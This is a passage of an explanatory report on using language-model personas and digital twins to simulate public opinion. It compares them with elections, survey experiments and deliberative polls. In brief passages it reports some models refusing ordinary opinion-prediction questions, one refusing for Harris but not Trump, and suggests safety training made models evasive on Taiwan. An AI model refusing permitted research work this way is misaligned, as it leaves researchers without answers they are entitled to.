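Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further towards Republicans overall, and less from misjudging how the states differed. It may have leaned this way because its personas started from the 2024 electorate, which chose Trump. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose past gives a model the least information. The simulation mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but underestimated their size.

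Verasight has a commercial interest in this result because its business is surveying real people. One of the three authors, G. Elliott Morris, also publishes polling averages on the site FiftyPlusOne. But an election result leaves less room for bias than a benchmark the company collects itself. A bigger limitation is that the 14 races are far from independent tests, because they took place on the same day and a national swing affects them all. The results were also preliminary, from two days after the vote. The number of winners predicted correctly means little, since many races were close. In late October, *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) had Democrats ahead by less than 3 points in four Republican-held seats.

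A forecast of the 2026 House elections erred in the other direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas invented biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The personas decided whether to vote, and for whom, through several steps modelled on research into how people answer surveys. The estimated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Even if the House polls understated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, this forecast would be about 6 points too high.

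Compared with personas that had only demographics, the added detail moved the estimate in the right direction, towards the Democrats, but much too far. Personas that received news favoured the Democrats more than those that didn't, although the difference was very uncertain. News had also made most results worse in Verasight's earlier national test. Users can't fix such errors by assuming that every simulation leans left, because Verasight's simulated Senate voters leaned right.

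Models also mispredicted opinion in the 2024 presidential race when asked directly, without personas. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a public dataset of predictions that Cen and other researchers collected almost daily during the campaign. Each model predicted what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they viewed a candidate favourably. All nine models in the comparison overestimated favourable views of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted more than 80%.

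Errors about Donald Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. Parikh and colleagues suggest they were smaller because models had learned from a decade of coverage of Trump, whereas Harris had become the candidate only months earlier. If so, models are less reliable on new subjects, for which pollsters have no earlier results. Internet access didn't correct the error. GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the period, so it couldn't have detected a shift in opinion. Some models refused to answer, including Claude 3 Haiku, which refused for Harris but not for Trump.

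The comparison isn't exact, because three of the five polls covered all adults, while the models were predicting voters' answers. That difference is unlikely to explain errors of 20 points or more.

### Why elections are an imperfect test

Elections are attractive tests of prediction because they end in an official count. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, points out that predicting a ballot count is very different from estimating something as fuzzy as how people would vote today. Opinions on euthanasia or abortion are even fuzzier than voting intentions.

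An election forecast also has to predict who will vote. A model could predict every citizen's opinion correctly and still miss the result because it overestimated turnout among young people. It could also get the result right by luck, if its errors about opinion and turnout cancelled out.

A ballot offers few options, usually labeled by party, so a persona's party and past vote are almost enough to predict the answer, as with presidential approval. Ballots also have no "don't know" option, so the tendency of simulations to leave out undecided people won't show up when we check them against election results. And people often vote for candidates whose views on abortion or the death penalty they reject, so a correct forecast of the vote is weak evidence that a model can predict opinion on either issue.

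Elections also attract many public forecasts, and a model that has read them, or can search for them, may simply repeat them. Some forecasts don't rely on opinion data. One forecast of the 2026 midterms, published in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, used no polls. A model could likewise do well by knowing the usual pattern of midterm elections and still be no help on a question about values.

Verasight calls elections arguably the best case for simulation. Alongside its Senate forecasts, it simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that had not yet come out. We could learn more about simulated opinion by comparing those answers with the real ones than we can from the Senate results.

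### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest early evidence that models can predict opinion comes from survey experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly choose some participants to read a message, such as an argument for a policy, and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answers of those who read the message and those who didn't.

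In their 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across 476 effects, the correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 couldn't have memorized from its training data.

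A model can get percentages wrong and still predict effects well, because much of the error can cancel when one percentage is subtracted from the other. Suppose 50% of people support a policy without seeing a message and 53% support it after seeing the message, while the simulation produces 70% and 76%. The simulated percentages are 20 and 23 points too high, but the simulated effect is only 3 points too large, and it correctly shows that the message increases support. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that human volunteers who don't resemble the population can also yield a treatment effect similar to the population's.

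In this invented example, the simulated effect, 6 points, is twice the real one. GPT-4's predictions were also about twice the size of the real effects, according to the economist Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who reviewed the expanded study that *Nature* published in 2026. This error doesn't show up in a correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. But it matters when planning an experiment, because the number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. A planner who expects double the real effect will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

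The expanded study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants in its main archive. It also tests GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many ways of influencing people. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results there than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone. Accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants. Several studies of opinion percentages found the largest errors among Republicans, so a model can be wrong about a group's current opinions and still predict fairly well how a message will change them.

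Another test found similar skill in GPT-4 but almost none in GPT-3.5. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked both models and 119 experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive others. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single experiment, so GPT-4 may not match experts elsewhere.

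### A test with registered predictions

These studies predicted effects, but pollsters usually want to know how people will answer a question. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had a model predict survey answers before they were collected. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, which interviews a representative sample of residents in Baltimore and the surrounding county every year. For each of the 1,271 participants in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile and that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions on 8 July, before the new survey of 1,161 residents began.

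The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the questions in the same order as real people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The last column shows how well two random halves of the real respondents agreed, which indicates how much of the order is noise.

| What the model had to rank | Model and real answers | Two halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to each question | 0.71 | 0.98 |
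| How much answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City compared with county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black compared with white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers compared with unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The predicted averages were also fairly close, with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers were far worse at ranking the averages, with correlations of about 0.2, so the model added information that the old survey alone did not provide. But with only 22 questions, the model's true correlation for the averages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

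Some individual predictions were far off. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the previous 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. It predicted that the average resident walked a few times a week, but the real average was closer to a few times a month. A user who saw only the predictions could not have told which questions these were. The simulated answers also had only about 60% of the variance of the real ones.

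The result for conservatives and liberals is hard to interpret, although it looks like the worst failure. Most of the new questions were about everyday matters such as local businesses, windows and travel, and the two groups barely differed on them. Even in the real sample, the questions that most divided conservatives and liberals in one half were largely different from those in the other half. A registered test on euthanasia or immigration, where the political differences are large, would be much more informative.

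## Does more information about real people fix the errors?

In the Baltimore test, GPT-4.1 had each resident's answers to 258 earlier questions, and its predictions still varied much less than the real answers. Other researchers have trained models on survey results or built digital twins from long interviews. These methods reduce many of the errors, some by about half, but don't remove them. Even twins built from two-hour interviews and survey answers are less accurate than an older public survey with the same questions at estimating what percentage of a population gives each answer.

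### Training on survey results

The cheapest remedy needs only percentages that pollsters have already published. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, along with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners and Republicans. They then fine-tuned several models, which means they continued the models' training on this narrower task. For each question and group, a model assigns a probability to every answer. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

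loss = Σ p × log(p / q),

where p is the real share of the group giving an answer, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose a group splits 55 to 45. A model that predicts 60 to 40 has a loss of 0.005, while one that predicts 92 to 8 has a loss of 0.49. The loss grows without limit as the probability of a common answer approaches zero. This training therefore penalises a model for leaving out a large minority, which assistant training doesn't do.

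Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions from surveys they had kept out of the training data. With the best prompt, Llama-3-70B's answers had an average earth mover's distance of 0.138 from real groups' answers. Fine-tuning reduced this by 32%, to 0.094. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey by a different organisation, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 40%, from 0.160 to 0.096. The remaining errors are about three times what sampling error alone would produce.

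Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were missing from the training data. It removed about 45% of Llama-2-7B's avoidable error for age groups, none of which were in the training data, compared with 47% for the groups that were. More data would help only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the gain, and the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

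In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to countries. They trained models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and questions. As a check, they also ran prompts that named a randomly chosen wrong country. The table shows the earth mover's distance for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

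| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countries in Africa, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| New countries in Africa, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

Nearly nine tenths of the average improvement appeared even when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mainly learned how answers tend to be distributed in any country, and it had learned little about particular countries that carried over to new questions. Its predictions also differed less between countries than real answers did. Cao and colleagues used the questions on religious and ethical values only while developing the method, so their reported tests don't show whether it works on moral issues.

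General models may also catch up with specialised ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that can run on a laptop and was trained without interviews or individual records. Its total variation distance on new questions was 0.047, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 0.033, with a few examples in the prompt. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, the specialised model scored 0.045, compared with 0.056 for giving every group the national percentages. The training therefore improved the estimates by only about one respondent in 100.

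### Predicting a person's answers from their other answers

Group percentages can't show which members of a group hold which view. To predict that, a model needs information about individuals, and the answers they have already given to a survey are a readily available source.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a telephone survey that followed Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three models five demographic facts about each respondent and the person's answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict the person's answers to 14 others. Although the title says "cross-survey", all the questions came from the same survey, and each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. The prompt also included the population's overall percentages, which a pollster wouldn't have for a new question.

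The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, predicted 52% of the answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer would have got 47% right, as would a statistical model that used only demographics. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 58% with the same personal information, but it had trained on about 960 other people's answers to the target questions. The language models gained something from the 28 answers, but less than a conventional method that could also learn from other people's answers.

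The models averaged 67% accuracy in predicting which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, but only 23% in predicting where respondents placed themselves between independence and unification with China, the central dispute in Taiwanese politics. The second question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the random forest got 56% right on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models evasive. But when they removed it, accuracy on this question rose from 12% to 19% for one model and fell from 28% to 19% for another.

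### Digital twins built from interviews

The best-known digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering subjects such as their life story, work, health and politics. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games and several experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, a language model reads the transcript and answers as that person. The researchers left out 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something the interviewer had asked.

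The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became famous for reporting that the twins were 85% accurate. That figure is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again and their twins match 68%, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is not the share of answers the twins got right, and that twins with only demographic information scored about 70% on the same measure.

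Park and colleagues revised the study in autumn 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and emphasising the raw figures. The last column below shows each raw figure divided by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
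| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that treats everyone as identical scores 75%, so the useful range of this measure is much narrower than it looks. Scores can also exceed 100%. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and the opposite answer otherwise, will repeat themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always gives the usual answer will match them 80% of the time and score 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

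Still, a gain of 12 points over demographics is substantial, and achieving it may not require two hours of conversation. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the interview twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no better than demographics.

The twins built with more information also made a more realistic sample. The spread of their answers was 87% of the real spread, compared with 70% for twins built from demographics. The average correlation between pairs of answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the real 0.12. Across eight such measures, the extra information typically removed about half of the error. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the interviews and surveys removed 69% of the error and raised accuracy to 75.2%, but that model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions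 it was tested on.

Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### A harder test of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins on a much wider range of tasks in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They started with a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions, mostly on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share a news article. They then gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers and had it complete the same studies as if it were that person.

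They measured accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale. Being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 gives an accuracy of 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
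| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to demographics did not significantly change accuracy, but it improved the correlation. This can happen when twins put people in a better order without getting closer to their answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person gave the higher answer.

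Correlations were lower still on political outcomes and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. The twins' average answer to a question was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the same error as averaging the answers of eight to ten randomly chosen people. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the twins' answers. In their revision, Park and colleagues checked for the same distortions in twins built from both interviews and surveys.

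| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins were closer to a model with no persona than to the person | Twins matched the person on 73% of answers and a model with no persona on 64% |
| Stereotyping | Twins were closer to a demographic twin than to the person | Twins matched the person on 73% of answers and a demographic twin on 69% |
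| Unequal accuracy | Twins were more accurate for educated, high-income and politically moderate people | The gap between education groups was 2.7 points, down from 6.9 with demographics alone |
| Ideological bias | Twins viewed both people and technology more favourably than participants did | Twins had almost no left–right lean, but still viewed people more favourably |
| Excessive rationality | Twins knew too much and made too few errors of judgment | The extra information brought no overall improvement in economic games |

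### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the twins had to predict. The General Social Survey covers subjects that also come up in an interview about someone's life and politics. The survey answers in the prompt could be even more closely related to the question being predicted. For example, a twin could use a person's view of sex between teenagers to predict their view of sex before marriage. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone will share a particular article. Peng and colleagues found that even a conventional machine-learning model, trained on 650 participants' answers to the same question, reached a correlation of no more than 0.29. The earlier answers didn't contain much of the necessary information.

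Park and colleagues' own twins also did poorly on a less familiar task, economic games in which participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. Twins built from interviews and surveys missed participants' choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time.

The correlations also measure different things. Park and colleagues mostly correlate one person's answers with their twin's across several questions, while Peng and colleagues correlate many people's answers with their twins' on one question. Twins that gave the average answer to every question could do well on the first measure, because most people give high and low ratings to much the same things, but they would fail on the second, because they would all give the same answer. For the interview twins, the correlation for personality traits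 was 0.83 within individuals and 0.56 across them. For the economic games, it was 0.48 within and 0.11 across.

Normalised accuracy can also hide the problem. An earlier test using the 500-question dataset found that its twins were 88% as accurate at matching people's answers as people were at matching their own. That is slightly higher than the well-known 85%, but the same kind of twin barely beat demographic twins in the 19 new studies. The earlier test had no demographic twins for comparison.

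The two results are therefore compatible. Detailed information helps much more when it bears on the question. This also limits what we can infer from either study about the digital twins that Pew and Verasight tested, which relied on profile data instead of long interviews.

### What remains on contested questions

The General Social Survey includes 30 questions on social and moral attitudes. Twins built from demographics matched 61% of participants' answers to these, twins built from interviews and surveys matched 69%, and participants matched themselves 79% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, these figures are 0.16, 0.40 and 0.62. The extra information closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins and the participants' own consistency.

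Most of that gain came from the survey answers. Survey twins scored 0.37 on the corrected measure without the interview, while interview twins scored 0.27. People rarely volunteer their moral views when they talk about their lives. Park and colleagues had a model search 200 transcripts, and it found that people had stated or implied their answers to only 24% of the social and moral questions, compared with 70% of those about facts and behaviour. In one case, the model inferred a person's view on the death penalty because they called themselves "very liberal or progressive". Such inferences are often right, but they are wrong about people who disagree with their own side on the issue.

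The twins also make the public look more ideologically divided than it is. Across 92 political and social questions, the average correlation between answers and ideology was 0.26 for the human participants, 0.57 for demographic twins, and still 0.38 for twins built from interviews and surveys.

An older survey matched participants' overall percentages more closely than their digital twins did. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey on 132 shared questions. The average total variation distance, where lower means closer, was 0.071 for the old survey, 0.106 for the richest twins and 0.244 for demographic twins. A new question has no old survey results to use instead, but the weak results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that twins may also be less reliable on new questions.

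A pollster who wants to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer to a new question has more reason to try a model fine-tuned on survey results than to build twins. Twins are more useful for studying how individuals differ, if their interviews or earlier answers cover the subject. They also require real participants, and Park and colleagues paid each of theirs $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. That cost makes sense only if researchers reuse the twins for many questions. For just a few, they could ask some of the same people directly and use the answers to correct the predicted totals.

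## Why use deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as a benchmark?

Most tests so far compare simulated answers with what people tell pollsters, sometimes about issues they have never thought about. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies record the judgments people form after studying and discussing an issue. This makes them a useful second benchmark, especially for how opinions change, although they involve few people and their results may depend on how the organisers run them.

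### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist. In a series of surveys on fictitious or obscure laws, 20% to 40% of people gave an opinion, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. In one experiment, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of people who gave an opinion on the imaginary act from 24% to 4%.

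HuffPost and the pollster YouGov repeated the question online in 2013, and 15% of people gave an opinion. They told other respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the proposal to Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. A language model could reproduce this pattern from party loyalties alone, and a researcher might take the match as evidence that the model's answers reflected what people thought of the law.

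Researchers disagree about why people give such answers. In the 1960s, Philip Converse noticed that individuals' answers changed a lot between surveys while the totals barely moved, and concluded that many people were in effect answering at random. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, argue that people guess what the question is about and then answer in line with their party. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 adults in Germany about six invented organisations, including a "World Space Agency". People who answered quickly were more likely to give an opinion, which suggests low effort more than careful guessing. Earlier studies they review found made-up opinions in 10% to about 70% of cases.

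Imaginary laws are an extreme case, and most adults have thought about abortion. But someone with a firm view on abortion may never have considered what the time limit should be, or heard the other side's best argument. They also have little reason to do either, since one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. The usual steps are:

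1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the population.
2. The participants answer a survey before they see any material.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which advisers with opposing views have checked for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. Trained moderators make sure that each group covers both sides, and keep their own views to themselves.
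5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. The participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and takes part in no discussions.

The discussion seems to be essential. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that when organisers have tested the parts of deliberation separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

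A citizens' assembly usually meets over several weekends and ends by voting on recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll doesn't try to reach a group decision. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this frees participants from pressure to conform, though an assembly can also reduce that pressure by voting in secret. For testing a simulation, the more important difference is that a deliberative poll records each person's answers to dozens of questions before and after deliberation, while an assembly's votes show only where its members ended up, sometimes on questions they helped write.

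### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. The research organisation NORC recruited them from its national survey panel, along with a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

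Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned toward its own end. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The table shows some of the largest shifts and one case where the parties did not converge.

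| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
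| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties rarely converged on a middle position. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who mostly became surer of their own position. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%. On the economy, mainly Democrats changed their views, partly because they worried about the cost, and their support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%.

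Participants also became less hostile to the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while it slipped from 21.8 to 21.1 in the control group. The estimated effect is the participants' change minus the control group's:

13.1 − (−0.7) = 13.8 points.

The effect on Republicans' feelings about Democrats was 14.9 points. These are large changes for one weekend, though the two sides still felt fairly cold towards each other. The rise was greatest among people who started with the most extreme opinions, but the most extreme category contained only 10 Republicans.

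### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and banned abortion in almost all circumstances. In 2016, a new Citizens' Assembly considered the issue. A polling company chose its 99 members at random and a Supreme Court judge chaired it, according to SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, a report by an anti-abortion group. The members spent four weekends on the issue and voted in secret on a fifth, in April 2017. Ireland held a referendum 13 months later. The table combines the official record of the Citizens' Assembly (2017) with the referendum result from Fortune's *Ireland Overturns Abortion Ban in Landslide Vote* (2018).

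| Who voted | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Whether to keep the Eighth Amendment in full | 79 to 12 against (87%) |
| Assembly | Whether to replace or amend it, or simply remove it | 50 to 39 for replacing or amending |
| Assembly | Whether the replacement should explicitly leave the law to parliament | 51 to 38 in favour (57%) |
| Assembly | Whether abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons | 64% in favour |
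| Public | Whether to replace the amendment with a provision letting parliament regulate abortion | 66.4% in favour |

The 64% and the 66.4% are nearly equal but come from votes on different questions. Someone could vote to let parliament decide while opposing abortion without restriction. None of the assembly's votes corresponds exactly to the referendum, but the vote on keeping the amendment in full comes fairly close. On that vote, the assembly was about 20 points more favourable to change than the public was in the referendum.

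Still, the assembly got the direction right when this was far from obvious. *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (McGrath and Baker, 2017) reported that people were still debating how much of the public supported wider abortion access when the assembly voted. The assembly's proposals also went much further than most people had expected, according to Social Europe's *The Road To Repeal*.

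However, the referendum was not an independent check on the assembly, because the assembly helped to bring about the result it seems to have predicted. A parliamentary committee reviewed its recommendations and scaled them back to abortion on request up to 12 weeks, whereas about a third of assembly members had wanted a later limit or none. All the major parties then backed repeal, The Journal reported, and voters went through a long campaign. A different result wouldn't have proved the assembly wrong either, because people who have studied an issue for five weekends may reasonably disagree with those who haven't.

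### What a simulation can be tested against

Unlike ordinary polls, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies record participants' considered judgments and how their views change, and provide a standard with some claim to legitimacy.

The second survey in a deliberative poll records participants' considered judgments. If simulated Republicans match the real ones before the weekend of deliberation in Dallas but not after it, the model has captured only their first reactions. An assembly's recommendations can also serve as a record of considered judgments, and researchers have developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure how well a group's reasons fit its policy choices.

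The record of how participants' opinions changed allows a stricter test than their final answers alone. A simulation could come close to many of the final answers by assuming that nobody changes their mind, so a useful simulation has to be more accurate than that assumption. For Republicans' average ratings on a 10-point scale, the assumption would have been off by only 0.2 points on repealing the estate tax, but by 2.3 points on refugees. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, chose America in One Room for such a test because the briefing is a standard text that a model can also read, and because the data include 13 characteristics of each participant.

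The case for treating the results of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as legitimate rests on the procedure. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a random sample of citizens, with balanced information and an equal chance to speak, is a fair way to form a view. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) relies on this argument when it uses deliberative polls to judge whether chatbots influence users' opinions in a desirable way. A model that reaches the same conclusion as the citizens doesn't automatically acquire their legitimacy, because it wasn't chosen by lot and has no stake in the outcome.

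### Objections to the benchmark

One obvious weakness is the number of people. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about 4 points for 526 participants, but 10 points for the 91 assembly members who voted on keeping the amendment. Changes of opinion are easier to measure than levels, because each person's second answer is compared with their own first one. But people in the same discussion group hear the same arguments, so their answers aren't independent. A standard correction for this is

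effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is how alike its members' answers are, from 0 to 1. The groups in Dallas averaged about 13 people. If ρ were 0.05, the 526 participants would be only as informative as about 330 independent people.

People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be unusual, perhaps better informed than average or more open to persuasion. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found little sign of this. Before the event, participants and the control group did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and were almost equally willing to believe that their opponents had good reasons for their views. But the control group came from the same survey panel, so any peculiarity of the panel would affect both groups. The event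 was also open only to registered voters, which excluded undocumented immigrants from the discussion about whether to deport them.

Briefing materials and moderators could push participants towards the organisers' views. Experts with opposing views checked the Dallas briefing, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But people don't always notice influence, and someone still has to decide which arguments go into a briefing. The direction of the shifts is better evidence against such influence. Participants moved to the left on four of the five topics but clearly to the right on the economy, which is hard to explain by a simple political slant. In a 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria, support for making the Roma live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, yet more people agreed that Roma neighbourhoods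 breed crime and disease. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Fishkin, who has directed or advised every deliberative poll that his lab lists, so independent evaluations would be valuable.

We also don't know whether another panel would reach the same conclusions. NORC's *America in One Room* reports a "similar convergence" of opinions when over 900 Americans discussed climate and energy online in 2021. But that event had a different format and a narrower topic, so it wasn't a true repetition. The best check would be to run two panels at once with the same materials. The gap between their results would show how closely a simulation could reasonably be expected to match a panel, as the gap between two halves of a survey sample does for ordinary polls. Results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant facts had changed since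 2019.

They also note that deliberation tends to bring the parties together more on complex policies than on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. The Dallas results may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if Americans deliberated about abortion.

Finally, a deliberating panel may stop resembling the public it came from. Ten months after the Dallas deliberation, participants had largely returned to their original policy views. Yet in October 2020 they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. They argue that the return to earlier policy views doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a fair defence of using the panel as a source of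 advice, but an accurate simulation of considered judgments could still be badly wrong about what people will tell a pollster next month or how they will vote.

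## Do simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do?

Simulated citizens change their opinions readily, but where they end up depends more on the model than on the people they talk to. Two studies from 2026 compared them with participants in real deliberative polls. In a Korean test about nuclear power, the personas of all six models leaned the opposite way from the real panel. In a test based on America in One Room, five models got either the direction or the size of a change in party hostility wrong. Both tests have weaknesses, some of which make the models look worse than they are. Models do better when researchers give them each person's real starting opinion or train them on real discussions.

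### Drift in early simulated debates

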